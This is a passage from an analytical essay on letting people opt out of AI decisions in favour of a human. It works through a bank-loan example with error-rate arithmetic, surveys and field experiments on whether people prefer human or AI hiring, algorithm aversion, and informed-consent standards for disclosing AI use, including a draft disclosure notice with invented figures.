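An opt-out differs from all the trials so far because people choose it for themselves. Suppose a machine errs in 8% of cases and human officers in 12%, and a quarter of applicants opt out. If those who opt out are typical applicants, the total error rate is 0.75 × 8% + 0.25 × 12% = 9%, so the opt-out makes decisions slightly worse than the 8% error rate of the machine alone.

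But people may opt out because the machine is bad at judging people like them. Suppose it errs in 20% of the cases of those who opt out. Since its overall error rate is 8%, it must err in only 4% of everyone else's. The combined error rate is then 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%, which is lower than if either the machine or the officers decided every case.

| Who opts out | Machine's error rate in their cases | Machine's error rate for everyone else | Total with the opt-out |
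|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicants | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| People whom the machine judges badly | 20% | 4% | 6% |
| People whom the machine judges well | 2% | 10% | 10.5% |

The opt-out changes the total error rate by the share of people who use it, multiplied by the difference between the officers' and the machine's error rates in their cases. In the second row, that is 0.25 × (12% − 20%), or minus 2 percentage points. The machine's accuracy for everyone else doesn't affect this change, so an opt-out could reduce errors even if Lobel is right that the machine is better on average.

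Whether a human option improves decisions depends on why people choose it. Joan's winter income and maintenance contract give her some reason to think that a model will misjudge her application. Another applicant may know that his business is failing and hope that an officer will be more lenient than the model. He would belong in the bottom row, because the model would have correctly refused him.

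Unusual cases may also be hard for people. If the officers err in 25% of these cases and the machine errs in 20%, the total error rate rises to 9.25%, even though everyone who opted out was right to distrust the machine.

If the bank can tell in advance whom its model misjudges, such as self-employed applicants, it could send all of them, including those who don't realise they would benefit, to an officer without waiting for them to opt out. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that humans and AI did better together when they divided the work, though this may reflect other features of the experiments. An opt-out makes decisions more accurate than sorting by the bank only if applicants know something about themselves that the bank doesn't.

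### What would settle the question

Banks, hospitals and agencies would need to publish outcomes separately for people who chose each route, and even that wouldn't be quite enough. If 5% of the loans that officers approve go unpaid, against 3% of the model's, the officers may be worse judges, or they may have had riskier applicants. Refused applicants also leave no repayment record, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

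A lottery would solve both problems. Suppose 2,000 people ask for an officer and the bank has enough officers for 1,000. It draws lots, and the model decides the rest:

| | Officers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved and repaid | 650 | 600 |
| Approved and defaulted | 50 | 40 |
| Refused | 300 | 360 |

Because the bank assigned applicants by lottery, each group should contain about the same number of good borrowers. The officers approved 50 more good borrowers, so they must have wrongly refused about 50 fewer. They also approved 10 more people who defaulted, which leaves about 40 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to compare the judge's decisions with and without the score.

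Whether that makes the officers better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a default costs the bank five times what it earns from a good loan, the 10 extra defaults cancel out the profit on the 50 extra good loans. The bank would make the same profit either way, but 50 more people like Joan would have their vans.

A field experiment on job interviews has let some applicants choose between a human and an AI interviewer, but no lender has published a similar experiment. California's rules would make it difficult for a bank to assign applicants to a loan officer or the model by lottery, because once someone with a right to opt out has done so, the bank may not run the model on her data. A bank that offers officers voluntarily and has too few to meet demand could run such a lottery now.

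## What people choose, and why

An opt-out improves decisions only if the right people use it, so it matters how many people want a human and what they want one for. Most of the evidence comes from hiring. In a survey experiment with American job seekers, about 77% leaned towards systems in which a human makes the decision. In a field experiment in the Philippines, 78% of the applicants who chose between a human and an AI interviewer picked the AI. Both results are probably right, because the job seekers were considering who should make the decision, while the applicants were choosing who would interview them.

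### Eight choices between hiring systems

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The researchers randomly varied six features: who decides, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, and whether it offers an explanation, an opt-out, a human re-review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent audit for bias. They used the answers to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that someone picks a system, averaged over the other features.

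| Change to the system | Change in the chance that someone picks it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +28.7 points |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 points |
| Appeal | +15.6 points |
| Opt-out | +12.9 points |
| Explanation | +12.8 points |
| Bias audit | +6.8 points |

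People chose a system in which AI decided alone 32% of the time it was offered, and one in which AI made suggestions to a human 60% of the time. Giving a human the decision had about the same effect on people's choices as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. These are averages, so the 12.9-point gain from offering an opt-out could come from many people who mildly like the idea or from fewer who insist on it.

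The experiment mainly tested whether people value these features because they correct mistakes. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of 1,000 qualified applicants and appeals reverse half of those rejections, appeals help 50 people. If it wrongly rejects 30%, they help 150. Someone who cares only about mistakes should value an appeal about three times as much at the higher error rate. But as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the effect of the appeal grew by only 0.1 points and that of the opt-out by 0.5. Wang and colleagues could rule out, with reasonable confidence, a change of more than three points in either.

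Human involvement didn't follow this pattern. Its advantage over AI deciding alone was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. People seemed to care slightly less about having a human when the system made the most mistakes, whereas error correction predicts they would care more. Wang and colleagues decline to conclude that people value human involvement less as errors rise. The drop appears only at the highest rate, and it isn't statistically significant in an alternative model of the same data.

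The results suggest that people want a human option for more than insurance against a bad machine. They fit the view that people also care about standing and respect, and so want to be able to reach a human however good the machine is. But the results could also have other explanations. The survey never said how accurate the human alternative was, and an applicant who assumes that a firm with an error-prone machine also has careless recruiters has no more reason to opt out at a 30% error rate than at 10%. Applicants may also doubt that appeals work at a firm that makes so many errors.

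Respondents may instead have just counted the attractive features. Judging by their pay, they took about five minutes on average over the whole survey, which isn't long to work out how an error rate should change the value of an appeal. Two other results make this more plausible. The opt-out added almost exactly as much to a system in which a human already decided as to one in which AI decided alone. And respondents preferred "AI suggests, human decides" to "AI screens first, human decides" by only three points, even though in the second system no human sees the applications that the AI rejects. If Joan's bank used the second system, an officer would officially make the decisions, but the AI could reject her application before the officer saw it. That difference should matter a great deal to anyone who wants a human to catch the AI's mistakes.

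### Four settings, 777 people

Hiring might be unusual, so it helps to compare it with other decisions. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 777 Americans to one of four settings. Participants separately rated how acceptable it would be for employees and for an automated system to assess the risk behind a decision, such as the risk that a borrower will default. The table gives the share who found each at least somewhat acceptable.

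| Setting | Human | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgages | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance premiums | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Prison sentences | 45.7% | 32.9% |

People significantly preferred humans to the automated system in every setting except insurance. Their views of the automated system varied less across settings than their views of the humans. The gap was small for insurance because only half of the participants liked having employees assess them. They may have suspected that the employees would favor the insurer, and some worried that employees would be under pressure to meet quotas.

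People who wanted a human involved in mortgage decisions gave reasons much like Joan's. They said that young adults, immigrants and gig workers may not have a long credit history, and that a human can override strict rules or notice that someone's circumstances have improved. Other participants thought that an automated system would be free of racism and bad moods. Many participants gave advantages and disadvantages of both, which a single rating can't capture.

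When Bosri and colleagues made these participants choose between an accurate system and one that treated groups equally, 75% of those in the mortgage setting chose accuracy. The bias favoured brunettes, though, which is probably easier to accept than racial bias.

### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

Nobody in either study gained or lost anything from their answers. By contrast, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) observed people applying for real jobs. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. The firm randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups: about 60% to an interview with an AI voice agent, 20% to an interview with a human recruiter, and 20% to a choice between the two.

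In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores and then made the hiring decision. Applicants knew this and were choosing only who would ask the questions. Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, the firm had automated part of the first, acquiring information, and left decision selection to people. In Joan's case, the equivalent would be to let her choose whether to describe her business to a chatbot or an employee before a loan officer read the transcript.

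The AI interviews led to better results for the firm and for applicants as a group:

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, and recruiters gave its interviews somewhat higher scores than their own. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. But the system had technical problems in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the evidence comes from one provider,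 one labour market and one kind of job.

Nearly everyone in the third group made a choice, and 78% of them picked the AI. The share was 82% among people who applied online and 69% among those who walked into a recruitment centre, where a recruiter asked them in person which they preferred. If online applicants didn't answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Some of these people may have picked the AI simply because they were already talking to it.

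Applicants who chose the AI scored lower on the tests than those who chose a human, 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in language and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. The differences are small, but an employer might be tempted to infer ability from the choice. Weaker applicants may have hoped that a machine would be less intimidating, but Jabarian and Henkel didn't establish the reason.

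People's general attitudes to AI only modestly predicted whether they chose the AI interviewer. In a follow-up survey, 77% of those who expected AI to be good for them at work had chosen it, but so had 65% of those who expected it to be bad for them. Someone who thinks AI threatens her career may still choose an AI interviewer to get the interview done sooner. The survey figures are rough, because only 14% of the people invited completed it.

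### Talking to nobody

Applicants can also reject a procedure by giving up on the job. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to confirm that they were still interested, 85% did so. Of those asked to do a live interview over Zoom, 68% stayed in the process, although this group had only 94 people. Only 40% of those asked to record answers to written questions, without an interviewer, completed that step.

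This is weak evidence that people avoid AI. The researchers told some applicants that AI would assess their recordings and others that the hiring team would, and AI assessment lowered completion by only three percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be as large as about six points. Recording video instead of audio put off more people than AI assessment did. Women were about five points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and many well-qualified applicants also dropped out.

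To find out why, Avery and colleagues showed similar invitations to 606 people who worked in these fields or had the right skills. Those who saw the recorded format guessed that the firm had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live interview, so they thought they had more competitors left. They also rated the recorded format less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 against 7.8. Applicants seem to have noticed that a firm can send out many recorded interviews without spending much time on each.

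The AI in the Philippines answered people and asked follow-up questions, which a recording page can't do. Perhaps applicants most dislike making an effort for a firm that makes none in return. But an AI interview can also require too much effort. In *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), researchers invited 4,323 applicants to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Nobody in that experiment had an equally long interview with a human, so the low completion rate may be due more to the interview's length than to the AI.

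### Aversion to algorithms

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human forecaster or decision-maker to an algorithm that generally does better. Some use the term more loosely, for a preference for humans when nobody knows which is better. If Joan knew that the model made fewer mistakes than the officers and still wanted an officer, she would be averse in the strict sense. If she had no idea, her preference might be perfectly sensible. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, trace the aversion to several causes, of which they emphasise five:

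- People want to make their own decisions.
- They feel that certain decisions, such as whether to grant bail or asylum, shouldn't be left to a machine.
- They believe that an expert knows things an algorithm doesn't.
- They don't understand why algorithms perform well.
- They forgive a human's mistakes more easily than an algorithm's.

Evidence about performance could change people's minds if they doubt the algorithm's knowledge or don't understand how it works. Sunstein and Gaffe hope that it would also weaken moral objections by showing people what they lose when they reject an algorithm, but this seems optimistic. Someone can accept that an algorithm makes fewer errors and still think that a fellow citizen should judge a defendant, because her objection isn't about error rates.

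Judging an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's is sometimes plain bias, but it can also be reasonable, because a person can learn from a mistake. A doctor who misses a tumour may look more carefully next time, whereas a fixed model won't improve until someone updates it. This reason is weaker if the vendor finds the fault and corrects it for every patient at once.

Other people would rather not choose at all, because they find certain decisions stressful or don't want the responsibility if things go wrong. Ray, for example, asked that a system make his treatment choices. Sunstein and Gaffe speculate that the wish not to choose makes some people prefer algorithms, but note that researchers have paid it little attention.

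### What control is worth

People who want to decide for themselves don't necessarily want much control. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. They remained more willing even when the adjustments allowed were too small to improve the forecasts much, and having more control didn't seem to matter to them.

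The Dietvorst result on what makes people accept an algorithm is encouraging for designers of AI agents. Joan might happily let an agent invest her savings if she could move its target for shares from 60% to 58%, which would do almost no harm even if she were wrong. The result is also a little worrying, because people can accept an algorithm without having real control over it. A company could win its customers' trust by giving them a setting that does almost nothing.

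Economists have tried to measure how much money control is worth to people. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had to distinguish between people who keep a decision because they expect better results and those who keep it because they like being in charge. In outline, they found the point at which a person was just willing to hand a decision over. They then asked her to value the likely results of deciding and of delegating as ordinary lotteries, with no decision attached.

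Suppose Joan values the lottery she faces when she decides for herself at $10, but will delegate the decision only if that gives her a lottery she values at $12 or more. She is willing to give up $2 to stay in charge. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond any benefit the rights brought them. If this carries over to AI, many people will keep making some decisions themselves even after machines become better at them, and they may understand what they are giving up.

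A follow-up in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), tested three possible motives: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in both countries. Self-reliance gives Joan a reason to manage her own savings, but it does little to explain why she would want a loan officer, because she isn't relying on herself whether a person or an algorithm at the bank decides. Sunstein and Gaffe likewise say that the wish for agency matters when the alternative to an algorithm is deciding for oneself, not having another human decide.

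People's use of their own AI agents broadly fits these findings. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent approve fewer actions but interrupt more, so they give up most of the individual decisions and keep the power to step in. Their habits also suggest that the settings people choose before using an agent, like the cautious rules in the permission study, poorly predict how much autonomy they'll give it after a few months. But programmers can test the agent's code by running it, so Joan's trust in an investment agent might grow more slowly or on worse evidence.

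### Why surveys and behaviour differ

The two results hardly conflict, because the American job seekers wanted a human to decide, and a human made the decision for every applicant in the Philippines. The American survey would have classed the recruitment firm's AI interviews as a system with human involvement, which respondents would probably have liked. The Philippine experiment didn't test how applicants would have chosen if picking the AI interviewer had also meant letting an AI decide.

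Wanting an option is also different from using it. The survey asked people whether they preferred a system with an opt-out, while the field experiment recorded whether people chose a human when they could. Many customers prefer a shop that accepts returns but never return anything. Similarly, an applicant may be glad to have the option of a human and still pick the AI.

Convenience probably explains much of the AI's popularity. The survey presented its human options as free, but human recruiters aren't always available. Among online applicants who eventually started a job, the median wait for an interview was 0.32 days with the AI and 0.51 with a human, and the average wait was 0.56 and 1.93 days. The whole process took longer with the AI, a median of 22 days against 19, because recruiters were slower to review interviews they hadn't conducted. Applicants could see how soon the interview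 would be, but probably not how long the decision would take.

The stakes differed too. The Philippine jobs paid roughly $280 to $435 a month, and many applicants were trying several recruiters at once, so a bad interview was rarely a disaster. People may well be more cautious about a mortgage or a cancer diagnosis. But in the ratings that Bosri and colleagues collected, the preference for humans did not simply rise with the stakes. The gap between the ratings for humans and machines was 31.5 points for job applications and only 12.8 for prison sentences, because many people disliked both ways of assessing prisoners.

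Familiarity seems less important than one might expect. Three-quarters of the American job seekers said that an AI system had evaluated them before, and they preferred human involvement about as strongly as the rest did. But few of them may have had a decent conversation with an AI system, which is a different experience from being filtered out by one. Differences between the two countries could also matter.

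A recruitment firm could largely settle whether applicants care more about having a human interviewer or a human decision-maker by letting them choose each separately and randomly varying how long they would have to wait for a human. If most applicants kept the AI interviewer but waited an extra week for a human to make the decision, that would show they cared more about who decides.

### What preferences show about rights

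Joan's bank can use figures like these to plan. If 22% of 10,000 applicants wanted an officer, as in the Philippines, it would need three officers to serve those 2,200 people, at the rates assumed earlier. Each decision would cost about $123, compared with $1,800 if only 50 people asked. This estimate is very rough because the 22% wanted a human interviewer, and some of them might not have waited for a human decision. But it suggests the human option needn't be as expensive as a bank might fear.

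The figures can't show whether Joan has a right to the officer. If she does, she keeps that right even though 78% of other applicants would rather talk to software, just as a defendant would keep the right to a jury trial even if most people didn't care about having one. A large majority in favor of human decisions wouldn't create a right either. People might want human officers because they hope for leniency, which the bank doesn't owe them.

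How much preferences matter depends on what the right is supposed to protect. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that citizens owe each other judgment by someone who could be judged in turn, and a survey has no bearing on that duty. Lobel treats a preference for a worse decider mainly as something to correct. If each person should choose for herself, the average preference matters little because nobody has to follow it. Preferences matter most if society decides together, but respondents in an online survey haven't debated the question, and their answers don't bind anyone.

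Treating use as approval is also risky. In the American survey, people's willingness to apply to employers that use AI averaged 3.24 out of 5, while their belief that such employers have the right to decide this way averaged 2.85. People who need a job will apply through a system they think is illegitimate, so the number of applications mostly reflects how much people need work. The same caution applies to the Philippine applicants who had no choice of interviewer, nearly all of whom accepted the job if offered it.

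Wang and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion about regulation, that a rule setting performance standards can't substitute for a right that applicants can invoke. Their data support this as a claim about what people value. This somewhat weakens the case for Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine, because many people would feel that they had lost something even if the machine was excellent. Huq could reply that governments have to weigh that feeling against the harm from more mistakes, and the survey can't settle how they should weigh the two.

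People's preferences also depend on what they know. When the Philippine applicants chose an interviewer, nobody knew yet that an AI interview would raise the average chance of an offer by 12%. Asking the firm's recruiters would probably not have helped, since 36% of them predicted that AI interviews would lead to fewer offers and only 15% predicted more.

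## What people must be told before they choose

Joan's bank, unlike the Philippine recruitment firm, could compare its routes before asking anyone to choose between them. It would still have to decide what else to tell her and judge how much she could take in. Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades because they generally need a patient's informed consent before treatment.

### Three medical standards

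Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that American states divide roughly evenly between two standards of disclosure. Some require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in similar circumstances, as the Kansas Supreme Court held in Natanson v. Kline (1960). The others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. That rule comes from Canterbury v. Spence (1972), in which a young man had back surgery without being told that it might paralyse him.

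British law goes further and also requires a doctor to disclose a risk if she knows, or ought to know, that the particular patient would care about it, as the UK Supreme Court held in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015).

The professional standard would do little for Joan. Banks don't usually tell applicants their error rates, so a bank that didn't tell her would comply. The reasonable-person standard would require the bank to tell her how long each route takes and how often it goes wrong. Under the British rule, an officer who knew that she earns most of her money in winter would also have to tell her if the model handles seasonal income badly.

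Cohen concluded that under either American standard, courts would rarely hold a doctor liable for not disclosing that AI had helped with a recommendation. The legal scholar Sara Gerke gave a similar assessment in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). A doctor also draws on lectures, journal articles and past patients, and nobody expects her to list them. Cohen sees a stronger case for disclosure when the AI largely replaces the doctor's judgment, or when the hospital adopted it to save money. In Perna v. Pirozzi (1983), a man asked for a particular surgeon, but two colleagues operated instead. New Jersey's highest court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate.

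Joan's first box is more like Perna's operation than like a doctor's reading, because the software replaces the officer. She is also choosing who or what decides, so the bank can't treat that as a background detail.

Patients disagree about how much they want to know. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* surveyed 54 people about AI that takes notes during appointments. Of these, 28 wanted their doctor to tell them about it, 13 didn't mind and 13 preferred not to hear. A man with a similar view in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he never asks about. A doctor could first ask patients whether they want the information, but Cohen doubts that people can answer before they know what it is.

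### What Mello and colleagues would disclose

Hospitals use too many AI tools to discuss them all with patients. In the medical journal JAMA in 2025, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and two colleagues proposed a way to choose which ones to tell patients about. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) gives some of their evidence that patients care. In recent surveys, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to know about its use in their care. But according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and her colleagues also warn that disclosing every tool would overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

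Mello argues in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* that a hospital should consider how great the risk of physical harm is and whether the patient could act on the information, such as by opting out. It can then decide whether to ask for consent, tell the patient without asking, or do neither. A system that warns nurses about sepsis carries a high risk, but patients typically can't opt out of it. Joan's loan involves no physical danger, but she can use the information to choose among the three boxes on her form.

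When a hospital does tell patients about a tool, Mello would have it disclose six things:

- that it uses an AI tool
- what the tool does
- roughly how it works, including the clinician's part
- why the organisation believes that it improves care
- how the organisation monitors its performance, including for subgroups of patients
- what choices the patient has about it, if any

This list works well for a hospital that has already chosen a tool and put a clinician in charge of it, which is the situation Mello and colleagues had in mind. It is less useful for choosing between a machine and a human. A bank could cover the fourth item with a favorable sentence about its model, but Joan needs the figures for both the model and the officers.

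### A notice for Joan

Here is a draft of about 100 words, with invented figures:

> **You choose who decides your loan**

| | Software alone | Officer who sees the software's advice | Officer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wait | 1 hour | 3 days | 9 days |
| Mistaken refusals per 100 good borrowers | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| The same for the self-employed | about 20 | about 16 | about 14 |

> We tested all three options on 1,000 past loans. Each option costs the same. You can switch any time before we decide. If we refuse you and you ask within 30 days, a different officer will review your case for free. We record your choice to check our results, never to judge you or set your rate. You can call 555-0142 with questions or complaints.

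The column headings show who decides and what the officer will see, because "human oversight" would be too vague. The bank should drop the middle column if its logs show that its officers approve whatever the software recommends.

The mistakes appear as counts out of 100 because people easily misread risk figures. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), which tested ways to present AI estimates of privacy risks, one participant thought a reader wouldn't know whether the wording meant her risk was higher or lower. The self-employed need their own row because the software makes the fewest mistakes overall but the most for them. If Joan, who is self-employed, saw only the row above, she would pick the software.

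Joan needs to know before she chooses whether she can have a refusal reviewed, because a review could change which route she prefers. Suppose every refused applicant asks for one, and the reviewers mistakenly refuse 14 in 100 self-employed borrowers, independently of the first decision. Software followed by a review would then wrongly refuse 20% × 14%, or about 3 in 100, and an officer followed by a review would wrongly refuse about 2 in 100. The gap shrinks from six points to less than one, and Joan might reasonably take the software's one-hour answer. Real reviewers know about the first refusal, so they would catch fewer mistakes than this.

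American lenders must give reasons when they refuse an application. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that these reasons are meant to help people correct errors or improve their next application. But they come too late to help Joan choose who or what decides her application.

An applicant also needs to know what the bank will do with her choice. Suppose the bank finds that people who ask for a loan officer default slightly more often. It could make money by charging all of them a higher rate, but careful applicants would then avoid the officers even if the model misjudged them. The bank needs a record of applicants' choices to compare the three routes later, so it should keep one and promise not to use it against her.

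The phone number is there so that people know whom to contact if something goes wrong, which is why one patient in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* wanted to know about AI in their care. In that study, 28 of 42 participants thought it important to be told about every use of AI, although some made an exception for trivial uses such as scheduling.

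The notice leaves out who is liable because the bank is liable whichever of the three routes Joan chooses, so the information wouldn't help her decide. A notice about her investment agent should include it, because the agent's maker may have written a contract that makes her bear every loss. The supplier's name, a description of the model and the rate of mistaken approvals can go on a second page. Joan may want to see that rate because she could lose the van if she's approved for a loan she can't repay.

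### The officer's error rate

A bank that licenses a model has probably tested it on past loans, so it can fill in the first column. It is much less likely to have tested its officers, and without the third column Joan would choose the human route not knowing how well the officers perform.

The law has rarely required professionals to disclose their own record. Cohen reports that most American courts treat a surgeon's experience as irrelevant to informed consent because they consider only information about the procedure. Wisconsin's Supreme Court disagreed in Johnson v. Kokemoor (1996). A surgeon had not told a patient how little experience he had with brain aneurysm surgery, and the operation left the patient quadriplegic. The court held that a reasonable person would have wanted to know about the surgeon's inexperience.

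Disclosing only the machine's mistakes can leave people worse off than disclosing nothing. If the bank prints "8 mistaken refusals in 100" for the software and no figure for the officers, some people will assume the officers make no mistakes. If 1,000 good borrowers switch to an officer for that reason, the officers will mistakenly refuse 120 of them, while the software would have refused 80. Cohen raises a similar worry that if only hospitals that use an algorithm must disclose its biases, hospitals have a reason not to adopt one, even when it is less biased than their current practice.

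The bank could measure its officers fairly cheaply by taking 1,000 old loans that customers repaid, hiding the outcomes, and having the model and the officers decide each one again. At 20 minutes a file, this would take about 330 hours for each of the two routes that involve an officer. The model's training data must not include those loans, and the officers should have a normal workload, because people are more careful when they know they're being tested.

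The test would still favour whoever originally approved the loans. If officers did, the files contain only people officers tend to approve, and the third column will look better than it should. The figures for small groups will also be rough, which is why the draft has "about" in its last row. If 150 of the 1,000 borrowers were self-employed, the model's true rate of mistaken refusals for them could plausibly be from 14 to 27 in 100, and the officers' from 9 to 20. A bank that hasn't run a test should print "not known" under the officers, so that Joan at least knows she is guessing.

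### Whether people read and understand notices

Some people won't read the notice. In a laboratory study reported in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), researchers paid 40 people to read news articles. Six said afterwards that they had missed or skipped the statement about AI in at least one session. The participants were mostly young people on a research campus who knew a lot about AI. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that users gave little attention to Android's permission prompts and often misunderstood them. Joan has more reason to read a notice about a $30,000 loan, but she may also be in a hurry.

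People who read a notice may overestimate how well they understand it. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. Participants agreed that a label was easy to understand 84% of the time, but the study didn't test whether they had understood it. High rather than low accuracy raised the chance of choosing a device by 21 percentage points among people who read health information well, but by only 8 points among those who read it less well. It seems more likely that many in the second group couldn't use the accuracy figures than that they cared less about accuracy.

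Even experts struggle with more technical explanations. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data-protection law requires, experts examined explanations of a bank's automated credit decision. Most found them unhelpful for understanding the decision or judging whether it was lawful.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a layered approach that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The patient hears one sentence about the AI, gets a short label that includes the AI's limits, and can open a longer explanation. The doctor then asks her to say in her own words what the AI adds and where it falls short. Joan's bank could similarly ask her which route leads to the fewest mistakes with self-employed people, and show her the row again if she gets it wrong.

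Cohen warns that most patients don't understand what doctors tell them, even after well-designed efforts to inform them, and that many who do understand are reluctant to use the information. But he suggests that disclosure might also change how the disclosing institutions behave. A bank that must print 20 next to 14 has a good reason to fix its model, and the fix would help self-employed applicants who never read the notice.

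### How disclosure changes choices

Telling people that AI was involved in a recommendation tends to reduce their trust, but it may have less effect on what they do. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 Americans in mid-2024 about six medical scenarios, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. For each scenario, participants were randomly assigned to read that the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator, or a doctor using AI.

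The odds that people trusted the doctor's recommendation were 41% lower with AI than with the calculator. For example, if 80% of those with an opinion trusted it with the calculator, about 70% would trust it with AI. The odds that they would follow it were only 16% lower with AI than with the calculator, and about the same as for a doctor alone. Trust may have been lower partly because participants had read that calculators can explain their predictions and that AI can't always explain its own.

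Longer disclosures can change decisions considerably. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, asked 103 patients of a New York hospital system about AI that listens to appointments and writes the doctor's notes. After a brief description, 84 consented, but 57 did when the description included details of the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. At least 27 people changed their answer because of facts that the brief version omitted. A hospital that wants its doctors to use the tool therefore has a reason to prefer the brief version.

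More detail doesn't always put people off. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, found that people were less willing to back a project after learning that its creator had relied heavily on AI, but more willing when the disclosure was more explicit. Explicit disclosure made the creator seem more competent. The patients in New York were given a different kind of detail, about companies storing their conversations.

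Zhu and colleagues also measured which facts made people more likely to choose the heart app:

| Change to the label | Chance of trusting the device | Chance of choosing to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds that a doctor checks the results | +15.5 points | +17.9 points |
| Adds how AI improves on usual care | +14.1 points | +15.6 points |
| High accuracy instead of low | +16.6 points | +14.9 points |
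| Adds a regulator's approval | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Sharing data only if the user opts in | +9.0 points | +10.9 points |

The second row suggests that people respond to a comparison with the alternative. But the label either described an advantage for AI or left the comparison out, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a table in which the human sometimes does better. None of these experiments gave people accurate error rates for both a human and a machine and then let them choose between the two for a decision that really affected them. Joan's notice would be a good way to run such an experiment.

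### Systems nobody can predict

A loan model approves or refuses applications, and the bank can count its mistakes. An investment agent might do something nobody has seen it do before, and its developers might replace the underlying model next month. Some people argue that nobody can give informed consent to such a system, because customers have to know roughly what they are agreeing to, and developers can't tell them what they can't predict themselves. On this view, a longer notice wouldn't help, since it would only list more things the developers don't know.

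The usual reply is that consent has never required full understanding. Cohen observes that doctors recommend aspirin without disclosing that they can't explain how it works, and nobody thinks this invalidates the patients' consent. (Pharmacologists worked out the main mechanism in the 1970s, after people had been taking aspirin for about seventy years.) He argues that it matters more whether the doctor has good grounds to believe the treatment works, such as a clinical trial or a regulator's approval. Patients would surely want to know if their doctor chose treatments with a Magic 8-Ball, because the doctor would then have no such grounds.

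This answers only part of the objection. Doctors didn't know how aspirin worked, but they had long experience of its effects, and the tablets didn't change from month to month. So people can consent to a loan model that nobody can explain, as long as the bank has measured how often the model errs. An agent in untested conditions is more like a new drug in its first human trial. Volunteers in such trials can still consent, because the researchers tell them that some risks are unknown, start with a very small dose and stop if something goes wrong. Joan could likewise accept an agent whose trades nobody can predict if she knows that it can't borrow money or touch more than $5,000 of her savings, so that $5,000 is the most she can lose.

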